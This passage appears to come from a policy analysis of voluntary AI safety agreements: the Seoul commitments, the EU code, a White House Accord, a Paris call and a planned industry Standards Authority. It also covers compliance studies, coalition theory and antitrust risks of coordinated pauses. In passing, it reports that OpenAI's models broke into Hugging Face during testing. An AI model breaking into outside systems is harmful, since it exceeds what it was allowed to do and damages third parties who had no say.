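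The text of the Seoul commitments was stricter. Each company was to decide what level of risk from a model would be intolerable and, by February 2025, publish a framework for keeping risk below that level. It promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do so. The commitments came close to a shared safety threshold but did not create one, because each company set its own.

The AI Act binds any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, whether or not it signs the EU code. Signing is one way to show compliance, and a company that refuses must show it some other way. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act, so its refusal is different from ignoring a voluntary pledge. xAI accepted the chapter on safety and security but not the ones on transparency and copyright, so its partial refusal is weak evidence of its attitude to safety rules.

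### The White House Accord

The Accord is a single page that six technology executives signed with President Trump. Its first layer is internal controls to monitor what models can do and to stop them from hacking into systems. An internal team must check that the controls work, an outside auditor must assess them independently, and a board committee must oversee this work. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

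The four layers are promises about procedure, and none specifies a level of capability at which a developer must stop. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the document does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method, so two developers could comply while applying very different tests.

The Accord had no deadlines for its first two months. On 3 December 2026 the signatories met the administration's AI task force and agreed to some deadlines, CNA reported. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. The companies still had not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls should cover, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制*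 (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Semafor.

The deadlines are a small improvement because they let outsiders see at least whether a company has hired an auditor, though not whether the auditor is any good.

### The Paris call

President Macron's meeting in November produced a text with more public obligations. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and to build mechanisms for interrupting them. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a common public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). None of the earlier agreements provided for such a repository, which would make it easier to compare developers.

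Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, but the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not. Britain and Japan did not sign either, though their leaders attended the meeting, as did the US Treasury secretary. The call remains open to new members, so some of them may still join. BetaKit notes that nobody has explained how the signatories will enforce the commitments. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA similarly complained that the call has no means of enforcement.

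### Has the Standards Authority launched?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had probably not launched their joint AI safety group by early December 2026. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the three developers hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. A news aggregator claimed in October that it had already launched, but there is no sign that any of the three confirmed this.

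OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a similar body in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage companies regulate themselves. He wanted it to test the most powerful systems before release and to get most of its money from industry.

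Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. They turned to a private body after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

The fullest public account of the plan is a Chinese report by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. It would also spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, which would be useful because vague wording has made them hard to check. The working group had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself or how membership would work. Its enforcement powers were also unknown, and without them it might be much like the Frontier Model Forum, but with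 a larger budget.

### Have members kept their promises?

The best measurement of compliance covers the White House commitments of 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half.

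The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to run it. They averaged 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent.

These scores measure disclosure, which is not quite the same as compliance. A company might guard its weights well but publish nothing about it, partly because describing its defences could help a thief, or it might publish an impressive policy and ignore it. Some of the 16, such as Salesforce and Adobe, are not known for training the most capable models, so a low average doesn't necessarily mean the leading developers performed badly. The study also could not show what the companies would have done if they had promised nothing.

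Low disclosure is a problem for any agreement that relies on rivals to respond to a breach. If 11 companies reveal nothing about a commitment, the others cannot tell which of them are keeping it.

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because each company agreed to publish a framework. By late 2025, many months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had done so. xAI had only a draft at the deadline and published a finished version in August 2025.

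In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 percent. These low scores suggest that letting each member write its own standard produced weak standards. They don't show that any company broke its Seoul commitments, because the criteria go well beyond what the companies promised there.

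Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its safety documentation until weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. The commitments set no deadline for developers to publish test results, so nobody could settle the dispute.

Much less is known about compliance with the other agreements. The Frontier Model Forum's members share information privately. The European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026. By early December, the Accord's first deadline had not arrived and the Paris call was less than a month old.

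### Why Meta objects

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects calls for the industry to coordinate on safety standards. Meta argues that no single public or private body should govern AI and that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). When Meta refused to sign the EU code in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected more narrowly that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act.

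Decentralisation has some advantages. Nobody knows where the safety threshold should be, and if every developer adopts the same wrong one, no developer will be using an alternative that would expose the mistake. A developer also knows its own models better than a committee does.

But Meta's argument works best when a bad product harms the company that made it, or customers who can go elsewhere. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they harmed a company that had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. A developer that answers only for its own products has too little reason to prevent such harm.

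Meta also has commercial reasons for its view, whether or not they influenced it. Three of its rivals would write the Authority's first rules, which would probably resemble what they already do. 李 reports that some people in the industry worry about a new barrier to entry, especially for developers that release their models openly. The planners did not expect to cover Meta or most open-model developers at first, though they could include them later if their models became capable enough. So for now, Meta would get any advantage that comes from its rivals waiting for tests, without having to do anything.

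Meta did sign the Accord. The text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* says that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is more or less Meta's position, so signing was less inconsistent than it looks. Meta did not join Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which opens by affirming a "common responsibility". But Zuckerberg called the Accord a starting point for industry-wide standards, so he may object to a body with power over Meta rather than to common standards.

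### Did weaker agreements attract more members?

Following the same five developers through all seven agreements is more informative than counting signatures. More than two dozen companies signed the EU code, which has legal force behind it, while six signed the Accord, which has none. These totals are hard to compare because many of the EU code's signatories do not train the most capable models, and the Accord may not have been open to everyone.

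| Agreement | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes | Yes | Yes | From 2024 | No |
| White House commitments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul commitments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | One chapter |
| White House Accord | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris call | Yes | No | Yes | No | Not reported |
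| Standards Authority (planned) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not reported |

All five developers signed in Seoul and at the White House in 2026. In both cases, each developer could decide what the promise required by writing its own framework or hiring its own auditor. Membership was lower where an outside body would interpret the rules, as with the EU code and the planned Authority. This fits Barrett's trade-off between how many members an agreement has and how much it requires of them.

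The Seoul text fits the Magdeburg experiment even better. In that experiment, halving the required contribution did not bring in more students, but letting members set their own minimum did. The Seoul text did not look shallow, since it included a promise to stop. Developers may have accepted that promise because they controlled the threshold that would trigger it.

The Paris call doesn't fit this pattern. Google did not sign it, even though its obligations are light and it has no obvious means of enforcement. Google had accepted the stricter EU code and was helping to plan an Authority that could be stricter still. Google might have disliked some of the wording or needed more time.

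The planned Authority has three founding members, the same number of developers that sign in the safety example when anyone can leave. This match is not good evidence for the model, because the model assumes that all developers are identical.

### Leaders and followers

The planned Authority's three founders are generally regarded as the leaders, with Meta and xAI somewhat behind. The developers that stayed out of the stricter arrangements were therefore mostly followers. A follower has more to gain from a rival's delay, and may have to spend more to meet a standard that the leaders wrote. The models that treat developers as identical cannot predict this pattern, because they don't distinguish leaders from followers.

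Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, is an exception. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, a charge that also raises antitrust questions. He did not object to guardrails and wrote that the dispute "is over who writes them". Two months later Cohere signed the Paris call. Cohere's position looks more like a disagreement over which standard to adopt, as in the example of the two friends and their coffee shops, than like free riding.

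In the theory of irreversible coalitions, a developer can refuse first and leave the others to sign without it. Something like this happened in September. According to 李, a White House plan for a public-private regulator stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it, and the other three then went ahead by themselves. In the theory, a refusal only removes one member, but if 李 is right, this refusal also helped to prevent a government-backed rule that might have covered everyone. The models don't account for the fact that a developer that expects a law to follow has a reason to fight the law as well as to stay out of the coalition.

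Five days after The Information's story appeared, all five developers signed the Accord, which is a weak agreement. Three of them also have plans for a stronger one. If it works, they might later persuade Meta and xAI to join. It could also give those two a reason to wait, because they would benefit from it while staying out.

### Did leaving cost anyone anything?

No developer seems to have formally left any of the six agreements. This is weak evidence that the agreements are stable, because a member that finds a promise inconvenient can ignore it, reinterpret it or miss the deadline without announcing it. The agreements also have no procedure for leaving and require little of members, so a developer has no reason to give up the good publicity of membership.

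The record of AI developers' coalitions looks more like the early years of Responsible Care than like the coalition models. Chemical companies could benefit from Responsible Care's reputation without meeting its standards, whereas the models assume that members either comply with the agreement or leave.

Developers accused of falling short of their commitments appear to have suffered only bad publicity. The eight Seoul signatories without frameworks faced no penalty, and Anthropic was still welcome at the White House in September after dropping its pause pledge in February 2026. That decision seems inconsistent with Anthropic's Seoul promise not to develop models whose risks it could not contain, although the Seoul text arguably allowed it by letting each company define its own limits. There is no public sign that any rival responded to these cases by relaxing its own safeguards, which is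 the punishment threatened in the models.

Only the EU code is tied to a law with large fines. Under the AI Act, a provider can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act, whether or not it signed the code.

### Other reasons to sign

Developers may have signed for reasons that have little to do with restraining their rivals, such as political pressure. An executive whose company needs permits, chips and government contracts might not want to refuse a president in person. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting without signing. Perhaps the pressure was not overwhelming, or perhaps nobody asked them to sign.

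Publicity could explain much of the timing of the Accord and the Paris call. Both followed the break-in at Hugging Face and public warnings from researchers who had resigned, when every developer had reason to look responsible. In December 2026 King Charles III hosted executives from six companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, for the launch of ten principles on AI. Under the principles, humans must always control the technology, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. They are not designed to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Developers can attend such an event without making any concessions, so their attendance is not evidence of what concessions they would make.

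Fear of regulation probably affected some developers more than others. Nvidia and Meta had opposed new rules, and a voluntary accord could make a law look less necessary. Fear of regulation doesn't explain the behaviour of the Authority's three founders well, because they had asked for federal oversight. They may instead have hoped to shape a future law, since, according to the Accord's text, its measures could later become law. Developers that signed to avert a law should lose interest once one becomes unlikely, while those that wanted to shape it should keep pressing for it.

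### Why seven cases prove little

Meta joined four of the seven agreements and stayed out of three. Those three would have given outsiders or rivals some role in setting or applying common rules, and the other four would not. If Meta's three absences had fallen at random, the chance of a perfect match with this pattern would be one in 35, though the pattern was found by looking for one that fit the record.

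But the rule about outsiders was devised after Meta's choices were known. One could also sort the agreements by who hosted them, whether they mentioned copyright, or which party held the White House. If 20 unrelated characteristics were each shared by exactly three of the seven agreements, the chance that at least one matched Meta's absences perfectly would be 44 percent. The date fits Meta's choices nearly as well as the rule does. Meta joined all three agreements from 2023 and 2024 but only one of the four later ones, so its attitude may have changed.

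The cases are also not independent, because the same few companies appear each time and each agreement affects the next. The EU built on the frameworks that developers wrote after Seoul, and the failure of the federal plan led to the private one. The host, who was invited, the terms and the level of public alarm also changed between any two agreements.

People outside the companies also don't know the payoffs that matter most in the models, such as what Meta thinks it would gain by joining the Authority or what Anthropic would lose by leaving it. Unless these payoffs are known, almost any pattern of membership is consistent with some version of coalition theory.

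The Authority could provide a better test if it launches and its rules ever delay an important release. Its members would then lose customers to Meta or xAI for a visible period, and observers could see whether a member leaves or quietly stops complying, and how the other two respond.

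## Could a shared safety standard be an unlawful cartel?

If the planned Authority ever delayed a release, its members might face a lawsuit as well as lose customers. In the models, developers do best when they agree to hold back, check on each other and punish anyone who cheats. Cartels do much the same with output and prices, which is why Bloch could apply his coalition model to them. A safety standard has a different aim from a cartel, but American antitrust law protects competition and gives little weight to other aims.

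On 18 September 2026, paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (now called SpaceXAI), alleging that the companies had formed an unlawful cartel by agreeing to slow AI development.

### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the Act only to unreasonable restraints. They usually follow the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. But some agreements are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without considering the reasons for them. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output.

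The court's choice of legal test would probably decide a case about a pacing agreement. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow down together as a limit on output, and that safety arguments would then probably fail. Developers that funded safety research together but set their own timetables would be in a much stronger legal position.

Section 1 covers only agreements, so a developer doesn't break it by slowing down alone, even if it hopes its rivals will follow. The plaintiffs accept this, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), but they object to the developers slowing down together. Their evidence includes the employees' July statement and the public support Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis gave Amodei's essay on 12 September, the day he published it.

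This evidence seems weak. Praising a rival's essay does not amount to agreeing on a speed, and Amodei was asking the government to permit the kind of talks that the plaintiffs say had already produced a deal. The court had not settled the question by mid-November, when the judge refused to let xAI separate itself from the case, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*.

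The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. As Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason. If the partners notified the government of the project, plaintiffs who win can recover only their actual losses rather than the usual triple damages. Joint testing of models could qualify, but the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. A 2004 amendment extended some of this protection to organisations that develop standards, but not to the companies taking part, so it would help the planned Authority more than its members.

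### Engineers and carmakers

The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden its members to compete on price when bidding for work, arguing that engineers who cut their prices would also do inferior work and endanger the public. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so an industry could not escape the law by arguing that competition was too dangerous in its own field.

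Developers defending a joint pause would make nearly the same argument as the engineers, but with better facts. The engineers' ban affected safety only indirectly, if at all, while a pause would stop the dangerous work itself. A catastrophe would also mostly harm people who had never dealt with the developers. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that a court might be more lenient for these reasons, but that a developer's lawyers probably wouldn't want to spend years in court finding out.

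A 1969 case shows why courts have reason to be suspicious. The Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association over their joint work on pollution controls. It alleged that since 1953 they had agreed to share patents and to install new devices only on dates they had all accepted. The cooperation looked public-spirited, but it also freed each carmaker from the fear that a rival would sell cleaner cars. They settled that year without admitting the charges, by accepting a consent decree, a court-approved agreement that banned them from conspiring to hold back pollution controls.

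A shared safety standard could go wrong in the same way if developers agreed not to add any safeguard until all of them were ready. The standard should therefore set a minimum and leave each developer free to do more.

Fifty years later, the Justice Department investigated whether Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen had illegally agreed with each other to limit emissions. The carmakers had reached a deal with California in July 2019 to cut emissions by more than the Trump administration planned to require. The department closed the inquiry in February 2020 without bringing a case, which is mildly encouraging for developers that make their promises to a government instead of to one another. But closing an inquiry sets no precedent, and critics saw this one as punishment for defying the president. Trump has also rejected calls to slow AI development, so developers could not count on the department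 to be lenient if they agreed to slow down.

### Which kinds of cooperation are riskiest?

No court has ruled on any of the following arrangements between AI developers, so the ranking is a judgement from the general law.

| What developers agree to do | Likely treatment | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Test models together and share the results | Rule of reason, perhaps with the protection for joint research | Low |
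| Use the same safety threshold | Rule of reason if each decides how to respond when a model crosses it, but closer to an output limit if all must stop | Moderate |
| Keep to a common speed limit | Probably illegal per se | High |
| Refuse to deal with outsiders that exceed the limit | Probably illegal per se if members control something outsiders need | Highest |

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's released models. Felstead suggests that they may have left out unreleased ones because they feared regulators. A rival that saw test results for an unreleased model would learn what was coming and perhaps when. Warnings about a new kind of attack reveal much less about a developer's plans.

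The legal risk of a shared threshold depends on how firmly it binds the developers. Felstead discusses Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's scheme, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and tells its rivals, who then pause work on similar models. If each developer decides independently whether to pause, the risk is small. If they sign a contract with each other to pause, a court might treat this as a plain limit on output. Each could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one developer's failed test would still stop another's work.

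Developers who enforce a speed limit through a boycott take on all the legal risk of the limit itself and also give the boycotted company good reason to sue. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a company alleged that a trade association had unfairly denied its gas burner a seal of approval, and that gas suppliers in the association then refused to provide gas for it. The Supreme Court held that this would be illegal per se if true. Courts have since been more lenient towards boycotts by groups that have neither market power nor control over something competitors need. Leading developers and their cloud partners might have both. Kapelko's proposal to exclude developers from deals to share computing power could carry the same risk.

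### Do developers need an exemption?

In his September essay, Amodei said it would help if the government mediated talks between developers or at least allowed them, with a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not think they needed a waiver, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express.

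Amodei and Lehane may disagree less than it seems, since both could be right about the talks they have in mind. The existing talks appear to be about safety cooperation rather than slowing development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Amodei also wants developers to agree on limits to the speed of progress.

Antitrust officials were mostly unsympathetic to an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption. Two days later, Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He said his department was considering updating its guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks, and that any leading developer with a concern could have a meeting.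 None had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

By 7 October, companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had proposed a much narrower bill that would let developers share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. According to a report relayed by Asianet Newsable, their proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. The proposal apparently would not protect an agreement to slow down.

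Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, also said that legitimate safety cooperation needed no exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most experts on a panel took a similar view but wanted guidance from the agencies. One cited the engineers' case to argue that agencies should not weigh safety against competition at all. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) went further and called the request for an exemption a ruse.

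Clear guidance was lacking partly because the agencies had withdrawn their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They asked for public comments on a replacement in early 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. On 3 December the Justice Department announced new guidance on AI, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026), but it concerns how prosecutors judge a company's control of its own systems rather than cooperation between competitors.

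A developer can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object, a procedure called a business review. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that business reviews and general guidance share a serious weakness because they govern only what the agencies do. Courts may find an agency's view persuasive, but subscribers and state governments can still sue, and only Congress could prevent that.

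### A standard that suits the leaders

Aidan Gomez of Cohere objects that leading developers could use safety standards to keep their lead, because they would write the rules for everyone else. This can happen even when the rules apply equally to all. A safety team or a secure data centre may cost a small developer nearly as much as it costs a large one, which can spread the cost over far more customers.

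Suppose developers A and B each make a profit of $1.5 billion a year and a smaller rival, C, makes $200 million. If C left the market, A and B would make $2 billion each. A compulsory standard that costs every developer $300 million a year would drive C out and leave A and B with $1.7 billion each, a gain of $200 million each even if the standard made nobody safer. A and B would gain from any standard that costs between $200 million and $500 million a year, so their support for such a standard is poor evidence that it is needed.

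The objection is much stronger against some standards than others. If A and B slowed down voluntarily and C did not, C would gain customers, as outsiders do in the models of free riding. A standard protects the leaders when outsiders have to meet it, either because the law requires it or because customers and insurers insist on it. A speed limit that applied to everyone could also protect the leaders by stopping followers from catching up. So Cohere has little to fear from a pause by its rivals alone, but it has good reason to care who sets the requirements for a certificate that its customers might demand.

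The leaders may still be sincere, since a company can believe in a danger and also profit from the rule against it. Even so, the lost competition would harm customers.

### Can better rules meet the objection?

Open membership is the easiest remedy to offer. Chinese state media had complained of a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Letting anyone join would answer part of that complaint, but a small developer that joined late would still face the same costs as other members and have to follow rules it had not helped to write.

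Large companies can also take over an open organisation. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of an influential fire-safety code. They and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic at its annual meeting, and they won by four votes. The Supreme Court held that the steel makers could be liable. Open membership therefore needs voting rules that stop one side from packing the meeting. Open membership could also make the legal problem worse for a speed limit, because a limit on output harms competition more when more competitors join.

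Basing duties on developer size is a better way to keep a standard from excluding competitors. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover only developers that build very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If such a rule exempted C in the example, C would stay in the market, and A and B would earn $1.2 billion each instead of $1.7 billion. They would no longer profit from the standard, so their support for it would be more convincing.

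Exempting C also lets it free-ride and possibly train a dangerous model. Revenue is a poor measure of danger when a small company can copy a large one's methods. A cutoff can also discourage growth, since a developer earning $499 million would not want to earn $2 million more if that brought a $300 million bill. Duties that increased gradually with a model's capability would reduce both problems, although someone would have to measure that capability.

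Public oversight takes the final decision away from competitors. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Department of Commerce could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a severe and near-term risk, so a rival could not block a release by itself. If Congress required developers to stop at a threshold, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because they would be obeying a law rather than an agreement among themselves.

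But leading developers can influence laws as well as private standards, and Anthropic wrote this draft itself. Antitrust law would do little to prevent this, because American courts generally protect companies that jointly lobby the government, even when they hope to hurt their rivals. Small developers and independent experts would therefore need real influence while officials were writing the rules. Oversight by a government that wanted no standard would not help either.

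### How legal doubt changes the bargaining

Felstead points out that the features that make a pause effective also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists. For a pause to work, developers need to say what they have promised, verify it and punish breaches. Each step leaves evidence for a plaintiff, so developers may prefer a vague promise that nobody can enforce.

The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows how much this can matter. When developers faced it every month with a discount factor of 0.9, the rule held if a rival responded to cheating within about six and a half months. Now suppose the risk of a lawsuit costs each developer $c$ a month for as long as the agreement lasts. If the response takes $L$ months, the rule holds only if

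$$0.9^L \ge \frac{1}{2-c}$$

For the agreement to hold, the rival has to respond in less than four months if $c$ is 0.5, and in less than one if $c$ is 0.9. An auditor who cut the delay from seven months to two would therefore save the agreement when $c$ is 0.5 but not when it is 0.9. Better monitoring can do harm if it increases legal risk more than it reduces the temptation to break the agreement.

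Under antitrust law, the more dangerous way to punish a developer that breaks a standard is also the legally safer one. Each of the other developers can lawfully respond by speeding up its own development, because that is ordinary competition. Jointly fining the violator or cutting it off from shared computing power would be less dangerous for the public but legally riskier. If the standard itself were illegal, developers could not rely on contracts to make it binding either, because courts generally refuse to enforce illegal agreements.

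Developers could still pace development without an agreement, by each watching what the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this is possible when each developer expects the other to hold back. Talking is the easiest way to create that expectation, but a plaintiff can use the talks as evidence. Even public statements are risky, as the September lawsuit shows.

Legal doubt also makes it harder to interpret a developer's refusal to join a standard. A developer that doesn't want a standard can cite antitrust risk, and its rivals will struggle to tell whether that is its real reason. An antitrust exemption for safety standards would remove that excuse.

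Developers therefore need the government's agreement to set any binding limit on speed. The government can ask for something in return for an antitrust exemption, such as a weaker standard or more control over the tests. It can also refuse, so a developer that prefers to race can block the limit just by persuading officials to do nothing.
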